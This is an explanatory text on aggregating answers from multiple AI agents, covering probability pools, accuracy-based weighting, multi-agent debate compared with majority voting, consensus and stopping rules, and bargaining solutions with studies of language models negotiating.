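The linear and logarithmic pools also behave differently when new evidence arrives. Suppose both agents see a clue that is twice as likely if the answer is 12 as it is otherwise. They update to 0.947 and 0.75, and the linear pool of these is 0.849. If the group had pooled first and then updated the pooled value of 0.75, it would have reached 0.857. The logarithmic pool gives 0.880 in either order. This property is called external Bayesianity.

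But the logarithmic pool depends on how the designer divides up the possible answers. Suppose one agent gives the answers 12, 16 and 20 probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Both agents give 16 a probability of 0.1, yet pooling over the three answers gives it 0.15. If the designer had only asked whether the answer is 16, the pool would have given 0.1. The linear pool gives 0.1 in both cases. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula avoids both problems, although one that always copies the same agent trivially does.

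The choice of pool can also depend on the rule used to score the group's probabilities. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes a result by Neyman and Roughgarden that matches each proper loss function with its own pool. A loss function is proper if an agent expects the lowest penalty when it reports its true beliefs. Squared error corresponds to the linear pool, and the logarithmic penalty corresponds to the logarithmic pool.

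### Where the weights come from

The most direct source of weights is past accuracy on questions with known answers, but small tests can mislead badly. An agent that is right 80% of the time has about an 11% chance of a perfect score on ten questions, and the formula would then give it infinite weight, so no number of other agents could overrule it. Adding one imaginary right answer and one wrong one to its record lowers the weight to 2.40, still well above the correct 1.39. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* notes that Nitzan and Paroush's result doesn't cover estimated accuracies. An agent's record on one kind of question may also be a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

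Agents' accuracies can be estimated without an answer key, from how often the agents agree. On questions with two possible answers, independent agents with accuracies of 0.9 and 0.6 agree 58% of the time, and two agents with accuracies of 0.6 agree 52% of the time. If an agent's accuracy is *p* and *d* = 2*p* − 1, the agreement rate of any pair is (1 + *d*₁*d*₂)/2. Three agents give three such equations, and solving them recovers 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, provided that every agent does better than guessing. But if the two weaker agents often make the same mistakes and agree 90% of the time, the same equations give estimates of 0.95 for them and 0.59 for the best agent.

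Ai and colleagues similarly estimated models' accuracies from their agreement and tested the resulting weights on four models, including GPT-4o. On MMLU, the weighted vote scored 90.4%, compared with 89.3% for plain voting and 91.0% for the best single model. On UltraFeedback, where the models predict which of two responses people prefer, the weighted vote scored 73.7%, compared with 72.2% for plain voting and 73.1% for the best single model. Weighting consistently improved on plain voting, but on MMLU someone with an answer key could have done better by using only the best model. On MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, weighting raised accuracy from 17.2% to only 24.8%.

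Stated confidence is easier to get, since the designer only has to ask the agents for it. It has an especially large effect in a logarithmic pool. If one agent reports 0.999 and another 0.1, the linear pool gives 0.55 and the logarithmic pool 0.91. In a logarithmic pool, an agent can also veto an answer by reporting 0. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, the model's own estimate of whether its answer was true was slightly misleading. The quarter of votes with the highest estimates were right 32.1% of the time, compared with 35.4% of all votes.

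A program can instead read confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to its tokens. Bahuguna measured how strongly Qwen preferred the option it chose to the next best one. Across all questions, this preference was more often high for right answers than for wrong ones. Among samples for the same question, right and wrong answers showed no detectable difference. Even when a sample disagreed with the most frequent answer, Qwen typically preferred that sample's option at odds of at least 780 million to one. This kind of confidence can help identify easy questions, but weighting votes requires telling which of several conflicting samples to trust.

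Agreement among samples was also an unreliable sign of a correct answer. When at least three quarters of the samples agreed, Qwen's winning answer was right 52.5% of the time and Llama's 28.6%. Bahuguna cites a study of financial questions in which 60% of the errors by two stronger models, GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, had consistency scores of at least 0.8 across rewordings of the question.

A judge model can also set the weights, but it can only estimate each agent's competence. *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges that apply the log-odds formula to these estimates. Suppose a judge rates one of the agents with accuracy 0.6 at 0.95. That agent's weight becomes 2.94, more than the other two combined, and the group's accuracy drops to 60%, compared with 79.2% for a plain majority vote. If the judge can override the vote, the designer should count separately how often it corrects a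 wrong answer and how often it replaces a right answer with a wrong one, as *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) does.

### Delegation among samples of one model

If all the agents have the same accuracy, their log-odds weights are equal and a plain majority vote is the best rule. This is usually the case with repeated samples from one model, unless something about the samples shows which are more reliable. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* describes an aggregator that uses two possible signs of reliability: how consistent the samples are and how similar their reasoning is.

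1. Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, writes 128 solutions to a multiple-choice question. A program divides them into 16 groups of eight, and each group votes for its most common answer.
2. Each group keeps more of its vote the more its eight solutions agree. The program measures disagreement by entropy, which is 0 if all eight give the same answer and close to 1 if they are evenly spread. A group split six to two has a corrected entropy of 0.30 and keeps 0.70 of its vote.
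3. The group passes the rest to other groups with similar reasoning. To compare them, an embedding model turns each solution's text into a list of numbers. The program subtracts the average for the question, because otherwise all solutions to one question look nearly identical.
4. The receiving groups keep part of this weight and pass on the rest in the same way, until all of it has settled on answers. The answer with the most weight wins.

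On the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, delegation scored 42.2% and majority voting 40.7%. On the 8,099 contested questions, where no answer got 12 or more of the 16 votes, the scores were 30.2% and 28.0%. No method of choosing among the groups' votes could have scored above 44.7% on the full set, because at least one group voted for the right answer on only that share of questions.

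On one philosophy question, delegation overturned a clear majority. Ten groups voted for a wrong answer and six for the right one. The ten had reached their answer by unrelated lines of reasoning, while the six had reasoned much more alike, so 53% of the weight the ten gave away went to the six. The right answer ended with 8.94 votes and the wrong one with 7.06.

The paper also derives a condition for such reversals. Suppose *k* groups support the majority answer and *m* support the other, with *n* = *k* + *m*. For each side, let *r* be the weight its groups give away divided by the weight they keep, and λ the share of the given-away weight that goes to the other side. Delegation overturns the majority if

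*n*(*r*₁λ₁ − *r*₂λ₂) > *k* − *m*,

where side 1 is the majority. In the philosophy question, the left side is about 5.4 and the right side is 4. A majority of 12 to 4 is safe if its groups keep at least two thirds of their votes on average. This formula predicted the winner on 96.5% of the contested questions in which one of the two leading answers won. It can't predict whether the winner is right.

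Delegation did better than plain majority on 366 of the contested questions and worse on 185. It goes wrong when the model is more consistent in its mistakes than in its correct solutions. On one engineering question, seven groups voted for the right answer and seven for a wrong one, and the wrong answer won because its groups agreed more internally. Trusting the less consistent groups would have given the right answer here. But in a pilot on 100 questions, two methods for choosing between such rules without an answer key did no better than the best single rule.

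The comparison also somewhat understates how well plain majority voting can do. The paper counts a tie as a wrong answer for majority, while delegation can break it. The paper also takes the majority of 16 group votes, which can differ from a direct count of all 128 solutions. An answer could win nine groups by five to three, lose the other seven by eight to nothing, and still win the group vote with only 45 of the 128 solutions. Some of the 1.5-point gain may therefore disappear against a direct count. The result also comes from a single small model.

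## Letting the agents argue and revise before deciding

Voting and weighting leave the agents' answers as they are. In a debate, the agents read each other's answers and can revise their own before the group decides. Many current versions follow a protocol that Yilun Du and colleagues proposed in 2023, in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*:

1. Each agent answers the question without seeing the other answers.
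2. A program sends each agent the question again, along with its own last response and those of the other agents. It asks the agent to treat them as advice and give a revised answer.
3. The agents repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The program counts the answers from the last round, and the most frequent one wins.

The protocol leaves several choices to the designer:

- How many agents and rounds to use. Five agents that debate for two rounds write 15 responses, three times as many as a vote among five needs. If everyone reads everyone else, five agents read 20 responses per round and ten agents read 90.
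- Who reads whom. Each agent can read all the others or only a few neighbours, or one central agent can read everything and write the response that the next round starts from.
- Whether to use copies of one model, copies with different roles (such as doctor or mathematician), or different models.
- Whether agents share only their answers or their full reasoning. Full reasoning lets an agent check the step where they diverge, but it takes longer to read, and a persuasive mistake can spread.

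### How much of the gain comes from the vote

A debate ends in a vote, so comparing it with a single agent can't show whether the discussion helped. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) therefore compared debate with an immediate vote among the same number of agents. It used five copies of one model on seven benchmarks, including arithmetic, medicine, formal logic and common sense. The table shows the average accuracy.

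| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| Vote without debate | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best version of debate | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| Two rounds with a central agent | 65.5% | 60.9% |

Choi and colleagues conclude that voting accounts for most of the gain usually credited to debate. More rounds of debate didn't help. When all the Qwen agents read each other's responses, their average fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 70.5% after five.

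The Qwen result depends heavily on one benchmark of 100 arithmetic questions, where voting scored 99% and two rounds of debate scored 76%. Without that benchmark, debate averages 73.4% and voting 73.2% for Qwen, while voting stays 2.3 points ahead for Llama. These results are good evidence that debate among copies of a small model adds little to a vote, and weaker evidence that it lowers accuracy.

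With the larger Qwen2.5-32B, voting (94.3%) and the best debate (94.0%) scored nearly the same on GSM8K. Oddly, a single agent scored 75.7%, less than the smaller Qwen model's 87.1%. Some of its errors may have been incomplete answers, since Choi and colleagues capped each response at 512 tokens. Voting and debate can both fix such errors without improving the reasoning.

### Why exchange can leave the average belief unchanged

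Choi and colleagues explain their result by modelling an agent's belief as an urn of coloured balls. Suppose each of three agents has an urn with three red balls, which stand for the right answer, and two black balls, which stand for a wrong one. To answer, an agent draws a ball at random and puts it back, so it is right with probability 0.6. All three agents then announce their colours, and each adds a ball of the matching colour to its urn for each of the three answers, including its own, so every urn now holds eight balls.

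| Right answers announced | Probability | Share of red balls afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 0.288 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.750 |

Multiplying each share by its probability and adding the results gives 0.6, which is where the agents started. This is because each announced answer is red with probability 0.6, so on average 60% of the new balls are red, just like the old ones. A single debate may move the agents towards the truth or away from it, but their expected belief stays the same from round to round. Mathematicians call such a process a martingale.

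The final vote even becomes slightly less accurate after one exchange. It is right 64.2% of the time, compared with 64.8% for an immediate vote, because the agents now share the same mix of balls and tend to be wrong together.

In the model, a right answer influences a reader exactly as much as a wrong one, whatever reasoning comes with it. If right solutions were convincing enough to add two balls while wrong ones added one, the expected share of red would rise from 0.6 to 0.66. If wrong solutions were more convincing, it would fall to 0.53.

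The basic theorem also requires each agent's belief to equal the average belief of the agents it reads. Identical agents that all read each other meet this condition, but a mixed group doesn't. Suppose one agent has two red balls out of five and the other two agents each have four out of five. After one exchange, the weak agent's expected share rises from 0.4 to 0.5, but each strong agent's falls from 0.8 to 0.75, so the group's average stays at 0.67. Choi and colleagues extend their result to such mixed groups. In this model, even agents of differing ability don't improve on average by debating unless correct answers are more persuasive than wrong ones.

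To see how much such an advantage could help, Choi and colleagues let any agent that had found the right answer keep it for the rest of the debate. After five rounds, this raised accuracy on formal logic from 50.0% to 68.3%. The method needs an answer key, so it only shows what a perfect filter could achieve. They also tested two versions that used the majority answer instead of the key. In one, agents that agreed with the last majority kept their answers, and in the other, agents adopted the majority answer 30% of the time. Over two rounds, both versions averaged about 76.3% with Qwen, better than ordinary debate but just below the immediate vote.

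### Repeated averaging and influential agents

In the urn example, every answer counts equally. *Reaching a Consensus*, a 1974 paper by the statistician Morris DeGroot, describes a model in which agents can give each other different weights. Each agent repeatedly replaces its opinion with a weighted average of everyone's opinions, including its own.

Suppose agent 1 gives the answer 12 a probability of 0.9, while agents 2 and 3 each give it 0.2. Agent 1 puts a weight of 0.9 on its own opinion and 0.05 on each of the others. Agents 2 and 3 each put 0.6 on agent 1's opinion, 0.2 on their own and 0.2 on the other's.

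| Round | Agent 1 | Agents 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Limit | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Agent 1's influence on the outcome, *w*, satisfies *w* = 0.9*w* + 0.6(1 − *w*), which gives *w* = 6/7, so the consensus is 6/7 × 0.9 + 1/7 × 0.2 = 0.8. The group ends up confident in 12, even though two of the three agents started out thinking it was unlikely and an equal average would have been 0.43. This is an improvement only if agent 1 deserves its weight, which the averaging doesn't check.

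The central agent in the tests by Choi and colleagues has similar influence, since all the agents continue from its response. With both models, the groups with a central agent scored lower on average than a single agent.

### When exchange does help

The best evidence that exchanging reasoning helps comes from groups of different models. Ruan and colleagues let the small model Llama 3.1-8B and the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 read each other's reasoning once. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, Llama's accuracy rose from 3% to 54.4%. It also rose from 43% to 79% on MMLU and from 88% to 96% on GSM8K. DeepSeek-R1 did not get worse after reading the weaker model's reasoning, and its accuracy on AIME rose from 70% to 72%. The urn model predicts that the stronger agent loses what the weaker one gains. That did not happen, so correct reasoning must have been more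 persuasive than incorrect reasoning.

This doesn't yet make the pair better than its stronger member, because DeepSeek-R1 was still the best source of correct answers on AIME. The MMLU result is also strange, because Llama would have scored only 62% by copying all of DeepSeek-R1's answers.

On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the group beat its best member. The Aegean protocol, with its default of three agents, solved 47%, while the best single model solved 18%. Ruan and colleagues didn't test a plain vote, but it could have solved at most 27%. Three agents that each solve at most 18 of 100 problems produce at most 54 right answers, and a majority needs two right answers on the same problem. The gain beyond that must come from the exchange or from the additional attempts.

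The result needs replication, since accuracy varies a lot between the experiments. The best single model scored 46.7% on AIME in one experiment, while five copies of Qwen3-8B, a model from the same pool, reached 95.8% in another.

Exchange should also help when agents can check each other's steps, as in the example where an agent that had answered 17 found its own arithmetic mistake. But checkable steps aren't enough. The small Qwen agents did far worse after debate than in an immediate vote on the arithmetic benchmark, where every step could be checked.

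Giving the agents different roles had a small effect at most. When Choi and colleagues gave copies of Qwen roles such as doctor and psychologist, debate scored 84.2% on medical questions and voting scored 82.4%, a difference of five questions out of 272. With roles chosen for mathematics, voting scored 93.7% on GSM8K and debate scored 89.0%.

### Choosing whom each agent reads

*Belief-Calibrated Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking for Complex NLP Tasks* describes a system that selects partners based on the agents' answers and beliefs. An agent's belief is the probability the model assigns to its answer given its reasoning. After each round, the system classifies the group as being in one of three states.

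- Full consensus requires more than two thirds of the agents to agree and to hold more than 80% of the group's total belief. Suppose five of seven agents agree with a belief of 0.9 each. If the two dissenters also have 0.9 each, the majority holds only 71% of the belief and the discussion continues. If they have 0.5 each, it holds 82% and the discussion ends.
- In partial consensus, at least two agents agree and hold more than half of the belief. The system then looks at the group of similar opinions with the most uncertainty. The agent with the lowest belief in that group reads the most confident agent from a conflicting group, while the others read confident agents who support them.
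- If there is no consensus, the two most confident agents in each group become leaders, and the rest read only them.

The theory behind this uses averaging like DeGroot's, in which followers converge on the average opinion of their leaders. Averaging makes sense for beliefs but not for answers to a word problem, so the practical case depends on the experiments. These used Qwen2.5-7B, with seven agents and up to three rounds. MATH is a benchmark of competition math problems.

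| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 73.3% | 71.9% |
| Self-consistency (vote) | 76.7% | 73.1% |
| Debate as in Du and colleagues | 78.9% | 76.1% |
| Belief-calibrated partners | 80.6% | 78.5% |

Ordinary debate beats voting here by two to three points, with the same model for which Choi and colleagues found no benefit. The two results don't contradict each other, because the benchmarks and prompts differ, but neither conclusion holds for every setting.

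Partner selection adds about two more points, but it works less well if an agent hears only from supporters (79.0% on MATH) or if the system picks leaders at random (78.3%). If any one of the three main parts is removed, the method scores slightly below ordinary debate on MATH, so the gain depends on all three. The success of selecting by belief is somewhat surprising, because Bahuguna found that the same model's token probabilities did not separate right from wrong samples for the same question.

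Another approach changes the agents' instructions. Hua, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Context Learning for Multi-Agent Discussion*, choose a different starting instruction for each agent from a prepared pool, to cover different ways of looking at the problem. Before each round, a small trained program writes each agent a new instruction based on the question, the initial instruction and the other agents' last responses.

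Training the generator brings the new instruction closer to the agent's previous response. Hua and colleagues show, for a simplified model, that this also limits how far the agents can drift apart. But training penalizes large departures from the initial instruction, so that the agents don't all start thinking alike. The penalty's weight adjusts automatically during the discussion. With a fixed weight, the agents tended to agree in the first round and solved fewer problems.

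Hua and colleagues report that, with four copies of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, accuracy on MMLU rose from 71.1% in ordinary debate to 92.5% with the method, and accuracy on MATH rose from 19.9% to 47.8%. However, they trained the method on 20% of each benchmark's questions, and the part that chooses the initial instructions learned from the correct answers to those questions, while ordinary debate had no such training.

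Their baseline is also much lower than in other work. A single agent scored 12.9% on MATH, compared with 73.3% for a Qwen2.5 model of the same size in the table above. The learned instructions probably help, but these comparisons don't show how much the instructions would add to a well-prompted debate.

### When to stop

A fixed number of rounds is too many for some questions and too few for others. In tests by Ruan and colleagues, agents needed 2.0 rounds on average to converge on GSM8K and 4.1 on AIME. Stopping at the first majority is also risky, because a majority in the first round may dissolve in the next, once agents have read the arguments against its answer.

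Aegean treats an agreement as stable once an answer has had the support of a set number of agents for a set number of rounds in a row. Suppose both numbers are two. In the 17, 17, 13 example, the answer 17 has a count of one after round 1. When the majority moves to 13 in round 2, the count restarts at one. If 13 keeps its majority in round 3, the count reaches two and the group commits to 13.

On GSM8K, committing to the first agreement gave 85% accuracy, while requiring two rounds gave about 98%. Requiring three or four rounds did not improve accuracy further, and four rounds took about twice as long as one. Aegean saves time by cancelling responses that can no longer change the result. On GSM8K, it used 1,300 tokens per problem, compared with 5,700 for debates with a fixed limit on rounds, and its accuracy was one point lower.

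Ruan and colleagues also prove that later outputs of the protocol are never worse than earlier ones. The proof assumes that an agent's revision is always at least as good as the best solution it has read. In their own test, however, Llama reached only 54.4% on AIME after reading solutions from a model that scored 70%, so the guarantee doesn't hold for real models. A stable majority may still be a useful stopping rule.

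### The cost of unanimity

The strictest stopping rule requires every agent to agree. If each of five agents independently supports the leading answer with probability 0.9, a majority supports it 99% of the time, but all five support it only 59% of the time. With ten agents, all ten support it only 35% of the time. A single agent that keeps making the same mistake can block the group indefinitely, and an agent with a correct objection comes under pressure to drop it.

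*Achieving Unanimous Consensus Through Multi-Agent Deliberation* (Pokharel, Dantu and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system built on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers keep and check. If the agents don't all agree within a set limit, the system marks the deliberation as hung and records an empty block. Any further attempt at the same problem must use a different set of agents.

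Three agents using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model took 2 minutes 33 seconds to agree on a GSM8K problem with two turns of revision, and five agents took 5 minutes 32 seconds with three turns. Over repeated rounds, accuracy rose for the 70-billion-parameter model but levelled off or fell for a 13-billion-parameter one. More discussion therefore doesn't improve accuracy when the agents can't tell right answers from wrong ones.

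Ruan and colleagues tested unanimity more directly, with five different models on IMO problems. Accuracy was about 43% whether three, four or all five had to agree, but waiting for all five took 26% longer than waiting for three. Unanimity makes more sense for decisions like a jury's verdict, where failing to decide does less harm than deciding wrongly.

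## Bargaining when the agents want different outcomes

Bargaining, unlike voting and debate, is for conflicts that have no right answer, such as the dispute over 12 or 20 hours of computer time.

There must also be at least one outcome that both agents prefer to no agreement. Suppose two agents share a computing cluster and have to choose schedule A, B or C. If they can't agree, each uses its own small machine, which is worth 2 to it, so the disagreement point is (2, 2).

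| Schedule | Value to agent 1 | Value to agent 2 | Sum of values | Gains over the fallback | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 13 | 8 and 1 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 12 | 4 and 4 | 16 |
| C | 4 | 8 | 12 | 2 and 6 | 12 |

A has the highest sum and B the highest product. The sum is a problem because the two agents' values have no common unit. Doubling agent 2's ratings to 6, 12 and 16 and its fallback to 4 would leave its preferences unchanged, but the sums would become 16, 18 and 20, so C would have the highest sum. The products would all double, to 16, 32 and 24, so B would still have the highest product.

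A change in an agent's fallback does affect the product. If agent 2 gets a better machine of its own, worth 5, it will refuse A, which is worth only 3. Its gains from B and C shrink to 1 and 3, so the product is 4 × 1 = 4 for B and 2 × 3 = 6 for C, and C is chosen. Agent 2 now gets 8 instead of 6, even though it never uses the better machine.

### Nash's axioms

The product rule comes from Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, who asked what two rational agents should expect from such a situation if each knows the other's preferences. His answer rests on four conditions, or axioms. In the terms used by Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, they are:

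- Pareto optimality: the agents never settle on an outcome if another one would be better for one of them and no worse for the other.
- Symmetry: if the agents' positions are interchangeable, they get the same payoff.
- Scale invariance: the outcome doesn't depend on the units or the zero point of either agent's values.
- Contraction independence: if some of the options that the agents didn't choose disappear, the choice stays the same.

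Nash proved that the only rule that meets all four is to choose the outcome with the largest product of gains. He illustrated it with two men who barter. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, so leaving it out would raise the total gain from 17 to 18, but it would lower the product from 12 × 5 = 60 to 14 × 4 = 56.

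The proof assumes that agents can agree on a lottery between outcomes and that they value it at its average payoff. A lottery with a 36% chance of A and a 64% chance of C is worth 6.16 to agent 1 and 6.2 to agent 2, so both prefer it to B. The lottery with the largest product has a 43% chance of A and is worth 6.6 to agent 1 and 5.83 to agent 2. If the agents can only choose among the three fixed schedules, the product rule still selects one, but the theorem no longer shows that it is the only acceptable rule.

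With lotteries, the proof takes three steps:

1. Change the units so that the best lottery gives each agent a gain of exactly 1. Scale invariance allows this. The gains from A become 1.74 and 0.26, those from B 0.87 and 1.04, and those from C 0.43 and 1.57.
2. None of these pairs adds up to more than 2. If one did, mixing it with the best lottery would produce an even larger product, which is impossible.
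3. Now add imaginary options until the set is symmetric and still contains no pair that adds up to more than 2. By symmetry and Pareto optimality, the agents choose (1, 1) from this larger set. By contraction independence, they still choose it after the imaginary options disappear.

The symmetry axiom means the agents count as equally strong bargainers. If they aren't, the designer can drop it and give each agent's gain an exponent that reflects the agent's strength, with the exponents adding up to 1. Agent 1 then gets schedule A if its exponent is above 2/3.

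### The Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules

Contraction independence is the most disputed of the four axioms, because options that nobody chooses may still affect what an agent can reasonably expect. *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces Nash's axioms with a different set that also leads to a unique solution. In this solution, both agents receive the same share of their own maximum gain, and that share is as large as possible. An agent's maximum gain is the most it could get from any outcome that the other would accept.

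In the example, the largest possible gains are 8 for agent 1 and 6 for agent 2. None of the three fixed schedules gives the agents exactly equal shares of these maximums, so the table uses the nearest equivalent, the schedule whose smaller share is largest. The egalitarian rule instead picks the schedule whose smaller gain is largest.

| Schedule | Shares of the largest possible gain | Smaller share | Smaller gain |
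|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% and 17% | 17% | 1 |
| B | 50% and 67% | 50% | 4 |
| C | 25% and 100% | 25% | 2 |

The Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian rules all choose B. If lotteries are allowed, the chance of A is 43% under the Nash rule, 47% under Kalai-Smorodinsky and 36% under the egalitarian rule.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives up contraction independence. Suppose a fourth schedule, D, is worth 32 to agent 1 and 2 to agent 2. Agent 2 gains nothing from D, so the product of the gains is 0 and the Nash rule stays with B. But agent 1's largest possible gain is now 30, so its share from B drops to 13%. The smaller of the two agents' shares from A is 17%, so adding D moves the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule to A, even though the rule doesn't choose D.

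In return, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule doesn't leave an agent worse off when its options improve, as the Nash rule can. Suppose schedule A becomes worth 4.5 to agent 2 instead of 3. The product for A rises to 8 × 2.5 = 20, so the Nash rule switches from B to A, and agent 2 ends up with 4.5 instead of 6. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule stays with B. Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions*, describes this as a choice between two incompatible properties. Among rules that meet a weak form of Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance, only the Nash rule has the independence property and only the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule has the monotonicity property.

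The egalitarian rule, which belongs to a family that Ehud Kalai studied in 1977, is not scale invariant. If agent 2 multiplies all its values by ten, its gains become 10, 40 and 60. The smaller gains in the three outcomes are then 8, 4 and 2, so the rule selects A instead of B. Somebody therefore has to decide how much a unit of gain for one agent is worth compared with a unit for the other. Hours of computing time or amounts of money may provide a common unit, but the scores that two language models assign to outcomes usually don't.

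Parties can also exploit the choice between rules. Nalebuff (2019) notes that when two framings of a negotiation lead to different results, each side picks the framing that favours it. A designer can limit this by fixing the rule before the agents know which options will be available.

### Alternating offers and monotonic concession

These rules describe which outcome the agents should reach, and a program can calculate it if the agents report their values. Otherwise, the agents need a procedure for reaching it themselves. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, the agents take turns making offers, and each rejection delays agreement. Suppose they bargain over the probability of A in a lottery between A and C, and each rejection shrinks both agents' gains by 10%. A rational agent accepts an offer if it is worth at least 90% of what the agent could get by making the next offer.

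Let *p* be the chance of A that agent 1 proposes and *q* the chance that agent 2 proposes. A lottery with a chance *p* of A gives agent 1 a gain of 2 + 6*p* and agent 2 a gain of 6 − 5*p*. Each agent offers the other just enough to accept:

6 − 5*p* = 0.9(6 − 5*q*) and 2 + 6*q* = 0.9(2 + 6*p*).

The solution is *p* = 0.474 and *q* = 0.393, and the other agent accepts the first offer. Making the first offer is therefore an advantage, but the advantage shrinks as the loss from delay gets smaller. If each rejection causes a loss of only 1%, *p* is 0.437 and *q* is 0.429. *Differentiable Normative Guidance for Nash Bargaining Solution Recovery* (Singh, Borkotokey and Kumar, 2026) restates the general result that the outcome approaches Nash's solution, which is 0.433 here, as the loss from delay approaches zero.

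An agent can demand more when the other is less patient. If agent 2 loses 20% of its gain each time an offer is rejected, while agent 1 still loses 10%, agent 1 can open by proposing a 76% chance of A instead of 47%.

Jeffrey Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin brought a different procedure, the monotonic concession protocol, to the design of software agents:

1. Both agents propose an outcome at the same time.
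2. If one of them likes the other's proposal at least as much as its own, they have an agreement.
3. Otherwise, each agent either repeats its proposal or concedes, which means proposing something better for the other agent. Nobody can take back a concession.
4. If neither concedes, the negotiation ends at the disagreement point.

The protocol doesn't determine who should concede. A common strategy, which uses an idea of the economist Frederik Zeuthen, is that the agent that would lose the smaller share of its gain by accepting the other's proposal should concede. *Approaches to the Bargaining Problem Before and After the Theory of Games* (Harsanyi, 1956) discusses Zeuthen's theory alongside Nash's.

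Agent 1 first proposes A and agent 2 proposes C. Accepting C would cut agent 1's gain from 8 to 2, a loss of 75%, while accepting A would cut agent 2's gain from 6 to 1, a loss of 83%. Agent 1 would lose the smaller percentage, so it concedes and proposes B. It would now lose 50% by accepting C, while agent 2 would lose only 33% by accepting B, so agent 2 concedes and they agree on B. A little algebra shows that the agent with the smaller percentage loss is always the one whose proposal has the smaller product of gains (8 against 12 in the first round, then 12 against 16). The concessions therefore lead towards the Nash solution.

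### Gains from misreporting

This assumes that the agents report their values and fallbacks truthfully, and they often have a reason not to. If agent 1 claims that its fallback is worth 5 instead of 2, its reported gains from A and B are 5 and 1, and C is unacceptable. The products are 5 for A and 4 for B, so the Nash rule chooses A, and agent 1 gets 10 instead of 6. Any claim above 4.67 and below 10 has the same effect if agent 2 is honest.

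If both agents claim 5, only B remains acceptable to both, and neither has gained anything. If both claim 7, agent 1 accepts only A and agent 2 accepts only C. The negotiation fails and each gets 2, although B would have given each 6.

Lying about the values of the options takes more care. If agent 1 reports a value of 3 for B instead of 6, B's product falls to 4, but then C wins with a product of 12, which agent 1 values at only 4. If it reports 3 for both B and C, their products are 4 and 6, and A wins with 8. The lie works only because agent 1 can predict how the rule will rank all three options.

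An agent can also gain by hiding its attitude to risk. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff between 0 and 1 that the candidate may charge. If both sides' payoffs change in proportion to the tariff, the Nash rule sets it at 1/2. If the candidate is risk-averse, so that its payoff is the square root of the tariff, the rule sets it at 1/3, and the candidate does better if it can pass as risk-neutral.

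Checking the fallback prevents the simplest lie, but an agent may still be able to change the fallback, for example by threatening to hurt the other side if talks fail. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extended Nash's theory to such threats.

For some decisions, a designer can choose a procedure in which honesty is the best strategy. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, no bidder can do better than bidding what the item is worth to it. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) ran 30 such auctions with each of two language models. One model bid its exact value every time. The other did so only once, so a language model won't necessarily bid honestly even when that is its best strategy. Its other bids were close, though, and the item always went to the bidder who valued it most.

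### How language models bargain

Two language models bargaining with each other almost always reach a deal, but they take longer than rational agents would. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller and a buyer alternated offers on a quantity and a payment for up to ten rounds, and only the buyer knew whether demand for the product would be high or low. The models agreed in 98.9% of negotiations and realized 95.4% of the possible joint gains. They needed 2.98 rounds on average, while rational agents that update their beliefs correctly would need 1.25.

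| | Agreement | Rounds | Share of possible joint gains | Share after the cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest models | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Middle models | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Weakest models | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| Rational benchmark | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% |

The last column is less alarming than it looks because it depends on the discount the experimenters set, between 10% and 60% per round. A round between two language models takes seconds, and Liang and Xu treat the discount as a stress test. If delay reduces a contract's value only slightly in practice, the strongest models' extra rounds are worthwhile, since these models find better contracts. A more serious problem is that the weakest models accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle models and none for the strongest.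 A program that checks each side's profit before signing would catch these contracts.

How the agents divided the gains depended on which company made the model. When copies of the same model bargained with each other, the buyer got on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. But the patience levels stated in the prompts had the largest effect, accounting for 90% of the explained variation in the division. These levels were numbers that both agents knew, as in Rubinstein's model. A user can write any number into the prompt, however patient they really are, so stated patience can work like a misreported fallback.

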